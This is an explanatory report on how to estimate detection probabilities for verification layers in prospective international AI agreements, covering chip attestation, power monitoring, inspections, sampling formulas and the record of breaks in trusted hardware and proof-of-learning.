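# Estimating detection probabilities for untested AI verification technologies

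## Why AI verification layers lack a measured detection probability

AI verification means checking whether states and companies keep to agreed rules on artificial intelligence. No treaty yet limits AI development, but researchers have drafted several, which rely largely on controlling hardware. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors can count chips, whereas code and data are easy to copy and hide. The verifier is the state or body that checks compliance, and the inspected state is the one being checked, which may cheat.

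A verifier would use several layers at once. Each layer is a measure, such as a visit by inspectors or a report signed by a chip, that could reveal a violation on its own. Its detection probability is the chance that it reveals a specified violation, by a specified adversary, within a specified time. Estimating how well the layers would work together requires that number for each one, and nobody has measured it. No layer has yet been used against a state trying to cheat on an AI agreement, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

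### The layers and their readiness

Chip attestation is a hardware-signed report of what a chip is, where it is or what it is running. Identity reports are the most developed, because modern AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key for signing messages. Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have also built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a feature that allows only an approved program to use encrypted data and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these in a pilot, though Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

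Location reports are at the prototype stage. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed response. A short delay shows that the chip can't be far from the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a rudimentary working version for Nvidia's H100 chip and say that Nvidia is developing its own. No one has yet built reports of what a chip has been running that are detailed enough to rule out a forbidden training run. These remain a proposal, and Baker and colleagues list the software protocol for them as an unsolved problem.

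Power monitoring uses the electricity that chips draw to infer what they are doing, or that they exist. Electricity meters are ordinary products, but the inference is harder because a verifier would have to predict how much power a declared job should use on a given set of chips, compare the prediction with the reading, and trust that nobody had tampered with the sensor. Baker and colleagues treat all of this as research still to do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that classifying a chip's work from its power draw would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. A draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), likewise describes power, heat and network traffic as giving only "some clues", and relies on cameras, on-chip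 mechanisms and resident inspectors for reasonable assurance.

Network taps, also still a proposal, would copy the data that chips exchange so that an analyst could compare it with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart judged that engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant device for overseeing chips in under two years and then fit it to existing hardware. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed how to design suitable taps and how to analyze the data they collect as open problems.

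Inspections need the least new technology. Inspectors visit a data centre, count chips, read serial numbers and examine a sample. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection as "currently deployable", and American officials already inspect exported chips. The same taxonomy cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding form of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would include short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to expose active deception. Video inspection costs less, but a live feed can be staged or, increasingly, faked with synthetic video.

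The remaining source is people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These all have long precedents in arms control and need little new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are.

Draft agreements rely on some verification layers more than others. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors, five include power monitoring to find hidden facilities, and four include on-chip mechanisms. The comparison does not estimate how often any measure would succeed. Avellar and Grunewald grade effectiveness as low, medium or high, and they give "high" both to on-site inspection, which is established practice, and to timing-based location checks, which no export regime yet uses. Such grades help officials choose what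 to fund first, but they cannot be used in a calculation. They were also assigned for export control, where the usual opponent is a smuggler, and a measure graded "high" in that setting may not merit the same grade against a government.

### Detection, false alarms and combined layers

Suppose that several layers all bear on the same violation and that they succeed or fail independently. The violation then escapes only if every layer misses it, so the combined detection probability is one minus the product of the miss probabilities:

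D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₖ)

If three layers have detection probabilities of 60%, 50% and 30%, their miss probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Assuming the layers fail independently, these multiply to 0.14, so the combined detection probability is 86%. Much of the appeal of layering is that three mediocre layers can make a fairly good system. But if one weakness can disable several layers together, the true figure may be far lower.

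False alarms, which signal a violation when none has occurred, accumulate across layers in the same way. If each of the three layers independently raises a false alarm in 5% of the years when the inspected state complies, the chance of at least one in such a year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A detection probability means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. A power monitor set to flag every small deviation would detect nearly everything, but it would raise so many false alarms that the verifier would soon stop trusting it.

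### The weakest goal

The formula applies to layers that a cheater must get past together. A cheater can usually choose where to cheat, though, and then the sum is a different one. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four goals:

- the inspected state's declarations of how it used its chips are accurate;
- the declared uses comply with the rules;
- declared data centres host no large undeclared uses;
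- there are no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips.

A cheater can hide a violation by defeating any one of the four goals. A rational cheater picks the goal where detection is least likely, so the detection probability of the whole regime is roughly that of its weakest goal. If the four goals have detection probabilities of 95%, 90%, 86% and 30%, the regime's is about 30%, and raising the first from 95% to 99% does not change that. The independent-layer formula would give 99.95% for the same figures, but it is right only if the cheater has to defeat all four goals.

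Baker and colleagues qualify this in two ways. Cheating at the weakest goal may be so expensive that the inspected state accepts a greater risk of detection elsewhere. The state may also split a violation across several goals, taking some unaccounted computing from declared data centres and some from hidden ones, so that each part is small. Splitting it could make detection more or less likely.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations need less computing power, the search for hidden facilities is the first goal to fail. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones that look like ordinary buildings. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might reveal them. For chips already under monitoring, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a full set of cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors is technically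 sufficient, with shutdown as the last resort. This assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but an estimate of detection probability has to re-examine it because the hypothetical violation used in later calculations, an undeclared 90-day training run on 10,000 H100-class chips, takes place inside a declared data centre.

### Random sampling

One part of verification does yield a well-founded probability. Suppose an inspected state declares N chips and has misused M of them. An inspector who picks one at random misses the misused chips with probability 1 − M/N. After n independent picks, the chance of having missed them every time is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − p, where p is the desired chance of including at least one misused chip, gives the sample size:

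n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used this formula, adapted from earlier work by Shavit, to see whether inspections would be affordable. He assumed that a serious violation takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. He also assumed that the world holds 2.5 billion usable chips, a figure he set far above actual production to avoid underestimating the inspections needed. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year if the violation used 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it used 100,000.

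The required sample shrinks quickly as the share of misused chips grows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from the research group Epoch AI. If 10,000 of those were misused, about 4,650 examinations would be enough. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in a single data centre were misused, 22 examinations would be enough.

These figures deserve more trust than a grade of "high" because the verifier counts N, assumes a value for M and controls the random draw, and a cheater who cannot predict the draw cannot influence it. However, the method covers only chips on the list, so an undeclared chip has no chance of selection however large the sample. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to an owning company.

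### Recognising a misused chip

Baker's 90% is the chance that the sample includes a misused chip. It becomes a detection probability only if an inspector who examines such a chip recognises it every time. Call the chance of recognition r. If the inspector succeeds or fails afresh with each chip, the detection probability falls to 1 − (1 − rM/N)ⁿ, and a larger sample can make up the loss. A cheater may instead have a single trick that deceives the inspector about every chip or about none. Detection is then r times the chance of drawing a misused chip, and no sample, however large, can lift it above r. For a sample sized to give 90%, the difference is considerable:

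| Chance of recognition, r | Detection if each examination succeeds or fails separately | Detection if one trick works on every chip or none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 68% | 45% |
| 10% | 21% | 9% |

Nobody has measured r for AI chips, and there are reasons to doubt that it is close to 100%. A chip that ran a forbidden training job last month may look exactly like one that ran a permitted job. The inspector then has to rely on records kept by the chip itself, and therefore on the integrity of its hardware and software. Methods for checking that integrity are unfinished. Baker's 2023 study said the whole scheme depended on developing secure, affordable ways to verify hardware during an inspection, and in 2025 he and his colleagues still listed comparing a scanned chip layout with its published design as an open problem. The 2023 study judged that some combinations of inspection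 methods could achieve at least 90% detection, but it based this on an analogy with nuclear inspections, not on trials with chips.

A smuggling prosecution shows that it can be hard to verify even whether an object is a working server. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that three men connected with a server manufacturer sent restricted machines to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place. Some of the replicas allegedly stood in for the real servers during an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. The Indian Express, in *Super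 Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, dates the relabeling to December 2025 and reports that the defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts. Another defendant, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

One case like this gives no value for r, because nobody knows how many similar stagings inspectors have exposed or accepted. It shows that private smugglers thought the attempt worth making, and a state could afford better replicas. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment runs and look for tampered labels. They also suggest using the serial number as a first screen, then confirming it with cryptographic attestation from the powered-on chip. That would defeat a dummy server, but the inspection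 would then depend on the security of the chip's key, so the inspector's r could be no better than the attestation.

An analyst can describe r, or any other unmeasured detection probability, with a probability distribution that shows how likely they think each possible value is. The distribution before new evidence is the prior, and the distribution updated on that evidence is the posterior. A credible range is an interval that contains a stated share of the distribution, often 90%. Someone who thinks every value of r from zero to 100% is equally likely starts with a 90% credible range of 5% to 95%. If an inspector then recognises a doctored chip in one fair trial, the range moves to about 22% to 97%.

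## Defining the violation and the detection to be estimated

A prior has to describe a definite event. "Power monitoring detects cheating" is too vague, because the probability depends on how the operator hides the cheating and how long the monitoring lasts. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated an electricity meter on the supply of a data centre whose operator claimed to be doing only inference (running finished AI models for users). Training makes the power draw rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, and the researchers wrote software to track that rhythm. With five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, but only 27% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. With a whole day of readings, it detected 87% of those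 disguised runs.

The answer also depends on the violation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same researchers, estimates how much undeclared computing could run beside declared work before the total energy looked too high. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, they calculated that in the worst case a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) One schedule they devised hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also take steps such as re-running the declared work. A power meter may therefore be good at detecting a large training run but poor at measuring how much computing a site has done.

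Anyone estimating a detection probability has to fix six things first:

- the violation, including the rule it breaks and whether it happens at a declared site;
- its size, in chips, operations or power;
- the time allowed for detection;
- the adversary's resources, such as money, skill, control of the site and knowledge of the layer;
- the concealment that the adversary attempts;
- what counts as detection: an alarm, a follow-up, or a finding that convinces governments.

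Resources and concealment need separate entries because a state may be able to do far more than it chooses to. In the simulations of training, the operator knows the detection software, its settings and the meter's design, and controls everything behind the meter, but can't tamper with the meter itself. The 87% would no longer apply to a state that could. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also state their assumptions openly, and choose pessimistic ones to make their conclusions more robust. This suits their argument that verification of many agreements appears possible, but is less suitable for an estimate, because pessimistic assumptions about every layer can make the combined figure far too low.

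The last item is easy to overlook. An alarm from the simulated meter shows that the power draw has a training-like rhythm, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that other things can produce one, including large batches of inference and the chips' own power management, so someone has to investigate the cause. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a cheater who wants to stay covert loses if exposed even once, but then turns to the problems of attribution and plausible deniability. If the state can pass off a mismatch as a fault, an alarm alone does not expose the cheating. Deterrence also depends on what happens after the alarm, since other governments will punish the state only if they believe the charge.

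### From a sign to a finding

One way to estimate the chance of a finding is to break the layer's work into steps:

1. The violation produces a sign that the layer could pick up.
2. The verifier collects the sign.
3. An analyst or a program recognises it as suspicious.
4. The verifier follows it up.
5. The follow-up resolves the matter in a way that governments accept.

The detection probability is the product of the five chances, where the bar means "given":

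d = P(sign) × P(collected | sign) × P(recognised | collected) × P(followed up | recognised) × P(resolved | followed up)

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, d is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a layer whose steps each seem reliable can still miss two violations in five. Multiplying the figures gives d exactly, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each figure is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. An expert who gives the general chance that analysts recognise suspicious readings is estimating a different quantity, which could be higher because the readings from a disguised violation may be the hardest to recognise.

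The breakdown also shows which improvements would help most. With four steps at 90% and one at 30%, d is about 20%. Raising the weak step to 60% doubles d, but raising one of the others to 99% adds only two percentage points. Published test results usually cover only some of the steps. For example, the 87% for the power meter covers only the steps up to recognition. If the verifier followed up 90% of the alarms and resolved 90% of those cases, the figure would fall to 70%.

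### Estimates for undeclared nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faced this problem earlier. It originally designed its safeguards around declared facilities. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reports that these safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although in every case the weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a weapon.

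Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, argued that an inspectorate needs detection probabilities for undeclared sites to justify how it divides its budget between declared and undeclared sites. Analysts could calculate these probabilities for declared sites but thought it impossible for undeclared ones, since a site could be anywhere in a country and nobody knew which signs would reveal it. The paper proposed four methods as a starting point for discussion.

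The simplest method is analogy. Safeguards at declared facilities can reach a 90% detection probability when every measure is in place, so the method assumes 90% for undeclared facilities too, and 45% if the inspectorate applies half the measures. Listner and colleagues concede that these figures are almost impossible to validate. Halving the probability is also doubtful, because if two equally good and independent halves of the measures together give 90%, each gives 68% alone.

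Another method uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Analysts list the signs that an activity would produce, estimate how often each sign would appear with and without the activity, and raise an alarm when the probability of the activity passes a threshold. A simulation then shows how often real violations trigger the alarm. The authors worry most about the prior probability that a state is cheating. Treating states equally would require giving them all the same prior, which the authors say hardly reflects reality.

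The detection probability can depend heavily on that prior. Suppose there are two independent signs, each appearing in 80% of violations and 10% of innocent cases, and the alarm threshold is 50%. If the prior is 5%, seeing both signs raises the probability of a violation to 77%, and the system detects the 64% of violations that show both signs. If the prior is 1%, seeing both signs raises the probability only to 39%, so the system never raises an alarm and its detection probability is zero.

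The inspectorate could instead estimate the chance of a miss from past cases, by dividing the number of missed violations by the number of all known violations. Listner and colleagues note that there are few such cases. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because it leaves out violations that nobody ever discovered.

Their remaining method is also a chain, but its stages are those of an intelligence agency's work: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. A 10% chance of a miss at each stage again leaves a 59% chance of detection. They apply the same formula to false alarms, so a 5% chance of error at each stage produces a false alarm 23% of the time. That figure is probably too high for a verifier who investigates before accusing anyone, because good follow-up clears some false alarms. The method needs a number for each stage, and they accept that these are hard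 to supply. It is most useful for showing where the process is weak.

### Size and concealment

For hidden AI facilities, size alone can change the answer from "probably found" to "probably missed". Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites holding from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses other chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Without concealment, the signs of a data centre weaken as follows:

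| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with similar signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar power, but few small buildings have such cooling |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

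A site with 10,000 chips needs about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building stands out. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. These differences explain why Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection near 10,000 chips, for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

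Deliberate concealment weakens this conclusion. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They suggest that roughly a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which would set a very loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The paper lists several limitations. The 10,000 figure rests on a single test of software that finds data centres in satellite images, and it does not establish the smallest facility that a determined search could find. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research suggests, and the range of possible concealment is very uncertain. The paper covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, how rival states would check each other, and what would follow a detected violation.

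Writers can quickly drop such conditions when they restate a figure. *Is a pause enforceable? New paper out*, a forum post announcing the work, specifies "without active concealment" but then says that a pause in AI development "seems enforceable" if a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It adds that concealment may raise the threshold. A reader replied by quoting the paper's stronger statement that hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 "cannot be ruled out with full confidence".

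Even the conversion from chips to power matters near a threshold. The table uses 10 MW for 10,000 chips, while Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or about 13 MW per 10,000. A specification should give both the number of chips and the power assumed.

### Detection over time

A layer that watches continuously has many chances to detect a violation, so it is convenient to describe it by a rate. Let λ be the detection rate, meaning that in any short interval Δt the chance of detection, given none so far, is λΔt. The violation survives all the intervals up to time t with probability (1 − λΔt)^(t/Δt), which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals shrink. The chance of detection by time t is then:

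P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Expressing detection as a rate makes it possible to compare estimates that cover different periods. A layer with a 50% chance of detecting a year-long violation has a detection rate of 0.69 per year. Over 90 days, the same rate gives a 16% chance of detection.

The formula assumes a constant rate, which is often wrong. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs with their most effective disguise and detected 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. A constant rate that gave 44% within an hour would have given 97% within six hours. The average rate fell from 0.58 per hour in the first hour to 0.16 over the next five and 0.04 over the rest of the day.

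Some runs were harder to detect from the start, and they made up more of what was left as the test caught the easier ones, though no individual run became harder to detect. The researchers calculated that the test would never raise an alarm for 25 of the 200 runs. When the rate is uncertain, an estimator should therefore average e^(−λt) over the possible rates instead of putting an average rate into the formula, which would overstate long-term detection. If some violations have a rate of zero, more time cannot raise the detection probability above the share with a nonzero rate.

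An activity can also become harder to detect over time. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) judges that an underwater data centre would be much harder to detect once built, though maintenance might still be clearly detectable. A verifier who missed the construction therefore can't assume the same chance of detecting the data centre the following year. If the detection rate changes, λt in the formula becomes the sum of the rate over the whole period.

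An alarm must also come early enough to leave time for follow-up before the deadline for a finding. At an alarm rate of 1% per day, the chance of an alarm within 90 days is 59%. If follow-up takes 30 days, only alarms in the first 60 days can lead to a finding by day 90, and the chance of a finding is 45% even if every follow-up succeeds.

### The example case

Later calculations use a hypothetical training run, called the example case, which has a value for each of the six entries. These values are assumptions chosen to make the calculations definite.

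| Item | Value in the example case |
|---|---|
| Violation | An undeclared training run in a declared data centre, on chips that the state has listed and says are doing inference |
| Size | 10,000 H100-class chips, drawing about 10 to 13 MW |
| Time allowed | 90 days, the length of the run |
| Adversary's resources | A government that controls the site and its staff, knows how each layer is designed, and can pay for specialists and custom equipment |
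| Concealment attempted | Whichever evasion route the government thinks most likely to succeed after studying the layers |
| What counts as detection | A finding, reached before the run ends, that convinces the other governments in the agreement |

An evasion route is a specific way of committing the violation while avoiding a layer. Each layer's estimate also needs an accompanying false-alarm rate.

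The sheet shows which published figures apply. Figures for satellite searches for hidden buildings do not apply, because the verifier already knows the site. Baker and colleagues say inspections should check for concealed rooms in the same data centre. If the chips were in such a room, figures for random sampling of declared chips would not apply either.

The power-meter results apply only in part. In the main simulations, the training run took 90% of the power used for AI work, and the researchers tested no share below 20%. If the declared site held 100,000 similar chips behind a single meter, the run would account for about 10%. The estimator would have to assume a separate meter for the hall housing the run, or find other evidence. The simulated observation also lasted only one day, so a 90-day figure requires an assumption about how the rate changes. The power traces came from a model.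 Published measurements support its training part, but the researchers have not checked its inference part against real readings.

What the verifier must detect also depends on the agreement's terms. If each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Of the four draft agreements with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban a run of that size, with limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The other two ban training only above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵. Under those two, the verifier would have to show both that the chips were training and that the run was large enough to need a licence, but power readings constrain the amount of computing only weakly.

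## Taking a starting estimate from the record of new security schemes

With the violation defined, the estimator needs a first value for each layer. In reference-class estimation, the estimator collects earlier schemes that made comparable claims, counts how many failed and how soon, and uses that rate as the prior. The estimate starts from this record rather than from a study of the layer's design because designers also study their own schemes before launch, and outsiders still often find a way through within a few years. The new scheme's merits justify a move away from the prior only if they would have distinguished the survivors in the record from the failures.

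The table covers attestation hardware, physical seals, codes designed to resist quantum computers, and a method of proving that training took place. Most of the hardware dates come from a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a security blog.

| Scheme | Claim | Proposed or launched | First serious break listed | Reported cost of a break | Did a repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Shields a program from all other software on the machine | 2015 | 2017 | Under €50 (2025 break) | Intel repaired it repeatedly, and new breaks followed |
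| AMD SEV | Hides a customer's work from the server's operator | 2016 | 2018 | Not listed | AMD announced a stronger version in 2020 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Also prevents the operator from altering the work | 2020 | 2023 | Under €50 (2025 break) | AMD repairs software flaws but not physical ones |
| Intel TDX | Similar to SEV-SNP | 2020 | 2024 | Under $1,000 (2025 break) | Intel treats physical attacks as out of scope |
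| Nvidia H100 confidential computing | Protects AI work on the chip | 2023 | 2025 | Under $1,000 | No repair for the physical weakness in the processors it relies on |
| Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Isolates work from the rest of the server | 2020 | None by March 2026 | – | – |
| Proof-of-learning | Faking a training record costs as much as training | 2021 | 2022 | Far less than training | No provably robust version exists |
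| Rainbow (signatures) | Resists quantum computers | 2005 | 2022 | A weekend on a laptop | No |
| SIKE (encryption) | Resists quantum computers | 2011, in its basic form | 2022 | About an hour on one processor core | No |
| Kyber (encryption) | Resists quantum computers | 2017 | None by 2024, when it became a standard | – | – |
| 94 types of security seal | Show whether someone has opened a container | Before 1997 | 1997 | Low | Small changes could improve many |

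### Trusted hardware

Chip attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that guards a secret key and signs reports with it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports. Among these environments, Intel's SGX has the longest record of attack and repair. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues surveyed the published attacks on SGX and measured how quickly repairs reached users. Across six prominent flaws, motherboard makers took about 52 days after publication to issue updates for half of their products, and owners often had to install the updates by hand.

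The verifier may also keep accepting reports from machines with a known flaw. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the SGX.Fail website for the same research, the discoverers of one flaw told Intel about it in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Intel scheduled an update for 29 November to let its attestation service distinguish repaired machines from unrepaired ones. In the meantime, the researchers bought a vulnerable computer, registered it on a blockchain that relied on SGX for privacy, and extracted the network's master key. The 112 days between publication and the scheduled update are longer than the 90-day training run in the example case.

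The physical attacks published since 2025 are worse news for verification. In September 2025, KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had broken Intel's and AMD's protections with a module costing less than 50 euros. The attack, Battering RAM, needs brief access to the server and leaves no trace. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it also bypassed AMD's fixes for the same team's December 2024 attack. In October, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, which costs under $1,000 and works on newer servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's attestation, so an attacker can run AI jobs without the protections that the chip's report certifies.

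AMD declined to repair either weakness. Its two advisories, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), place physical attacks outside what the product promises to resist. That is reasonable when the customer is a bank renting servers from a cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, states that the customer trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the chip. In the example case, the host is the inspected state, so the product can meet its specification even though the verifier's layer has failed.

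As a partial remedy, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a certificate showing which organisation manages a machine, so that users can insist on machines in guarded buildings. Checking the certificate takes a few milliseconds. But the scheme assumes that the attacker can't enter the building, so it would help a verifier only if someone other than the inspected state guarded the servers.

More breaks followed in 2026. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* lists StackWarp in January, the physical attack DDRop, which costs under $200, in September, and a pair called Mior and Skyfall in November. Tom's Hardware reported another, Fabricked, which can forge attestation reports without physical access and worked every time in the researchers' tests. Software and physical flaws have very different repair records. AMD told SecurityWeek that server patches for StackWarp had been available since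 July 2025, six months before publication. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the server repairs for Fabricked to November and December 2025, several months before the researchers disclosed it in April. A verifier who insisted on current software would have fixed both flaws in time, provided nobody else had found them first.

The physical weakness is partly a commercial choice. Sakurai notes that an older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because the protection slowed the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes manufacturers across the industry giving up physical resistance for speed. Designers of a verification chip could choose physical resistance instead, which would be a legitimate reason to rate the chip above its reference class. As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for such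 hardware.

### Proofs of training, codes and seals

Proof-of-learning was an attempt to verify training without trusting the chip. The trainer saves copies of the model at intervals, and the verifier re-runs some of the steps between them to see whether the results match. Its inventors argued in 2021 that forging such a record would take as much work as doing the training. If so, a state whose chips had spent 90 days on a forbidden job could not fake a record showing that they had spent that time on a permitted one.

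The claim lasted about a year. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that other researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little computation, much as attackers have overcome many published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) then examined the method's assumptions and concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works. Three years later, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool this kind of re-running.

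Codes make a useful comparison because we know how many were tested as well as how many were broken. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public competition for codes that quantum computers could not break, and accepted 69 candidates into its first round in 2017. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes*, counted published breaks in nearly half of them by the end of 2022. Some failed late, including Rainbow, which had reached the final round and was 17 years old when a researcher broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. Kyber survived the same scrutiny, and NIST made it a standard in 2024.

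Seals matter because inspectors would use them on cameras, sensors and server cabinets. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals*, Johnston and Garcia (1997) found quick, cheap ways to defeat all 94 types they studied, and more expensive seals were not reliably better. They also thought that minor changes to the seals or to how inspectors used them would improve many of them. This record supports a low starting estimate for a seal as sold, and a higher one for a seal that inspectors have redesigned in response to attacks.

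### A worked survival estimate

Suppose engineers propose a new attestation chip, and an estimator wants to know the chance that nobody will publish a serious break within three years of its launch. The closest reference class is the six hardware schemes in the table. In whole years, SGX, SEV and the H100's protections each lasted two years before a break, SEV-SNP lasted three and TDX lasted four. Nitro Enclaves had lasted six years without a listed break. Leaving it out would bias the estimate against new schemes, so its six years count as time observed. The total is five breaks in 19 scheme-years.

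Let k be the number of breaks, T the scheme-years observed and λ the break rate. If the estimator starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the posterior for λ is proportional to λᵏe^(−λT). As with detection rates, the estimator should average the survival chance e^(−λt) over that distribution. The result is:

S(t) = (T / (T + t))^(k+1)

For three years, S = (19/22)⁶, or about 41%. For one year it is 74%, and for five years 25%. The 90% credible range for the three-year figure is wide, from 19% to 66%, because five breaks are not much evidence.

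The estimate depends on which schemes are counted and when each is considered broken. The first breaks of SGX leaked information, which may not be enough to forge a report. Dating the SGX break to 2018, when a stronger attack appeared, raises the estimate only to 43%. Excluding Nitro Enclaves lowers it to 29%. The NIST candidates would give about two-thirds, if the breaks came at a steady rate over the five years. But those candidates are mathematical designs with no physical parts for an attacker to reach, so they are a poorer match for a chip in a hostile state's building.

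Survival is not yet a detection probability. If d₁ is the layer's detection probability while the scheme is unbroken and d₀ its value after a break, the starting estimate is:

d = S·d₁ + (1 − S)·d₀

Suppose d₁ is 90% and d₀ is 20%. With S at 41%, d is about 49%. This estimate applies only to a new design and a violation three years after launch. The H100-class chips in the example case already have a published break, and the government controlling their site has the physical access the break requires. For these chips, S is zero and the starting estimate is d₀, or 20%.

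### Biases in the record

Reporters and researchers write about schemes that break and seldom about those that hold up, so a table assembled from their work will contain too many failures. The NIST count avoids this because the list of entrants existed before anyone knew which would fail. An estimator should look for that kind of list first.

The opposite error arises with schemes that few people have studied. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which examines Nvidia's protections, describes them as proprietary, highly complex and hard for researchers to inspect. A lack of published breaks in such a system is weak evidence that it is strong. The first break may also have come before the first published one, because an intelligence agency that found a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret. Even the people who found and disclosed the SGX flaw kept it private for eight months.

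The hardware breaks are also less independent than the calculation assumes. For example, TEE.fail affected Intel, AMD and Nvidia products at once. Five breaks that share causes provide less information than five independent ones, so the true uncertainty is greater than the credible range suggests.

The researchers only had to succeed on a few machines that they owned, with no one watching, while a cheater would have to succeed in a working data centre. The example case involves 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers at eight chips each. If every server needed its own $1,000 device, the parts would cost $1.25 million, which a government could easily afford. But technicians would have to open the servers without an inspector or a camera noticing, keep them running for 90 days, and keep the work secret. The price of parts doesn't account for the skill and access required, which are scored separately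 under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products. So d₀ should usually be above zero. How far above depends on whether the cheater must tamper with every machine or can reuse one stolen key, which is harder if the verifier checks each chip's identity.

### Why an estimate needs a date

An estimate made in November 2024 would have missed all the cheap physical attacks described here. Anyone who copied it into a model two years later would have been relying on an outdated list of known weaknesses. The Estonian company Cybernetica addresses this problem by reissuing its survey of attacks on Intel's hardware, *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025). Its change log lists new attacks added in January 2023, January 2024 and February 2025. A detection estimate should likewise include its date, the hardware and software versions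 it covers, the breaks known at the time, and a date for review. A new break should trigger an earlier review.

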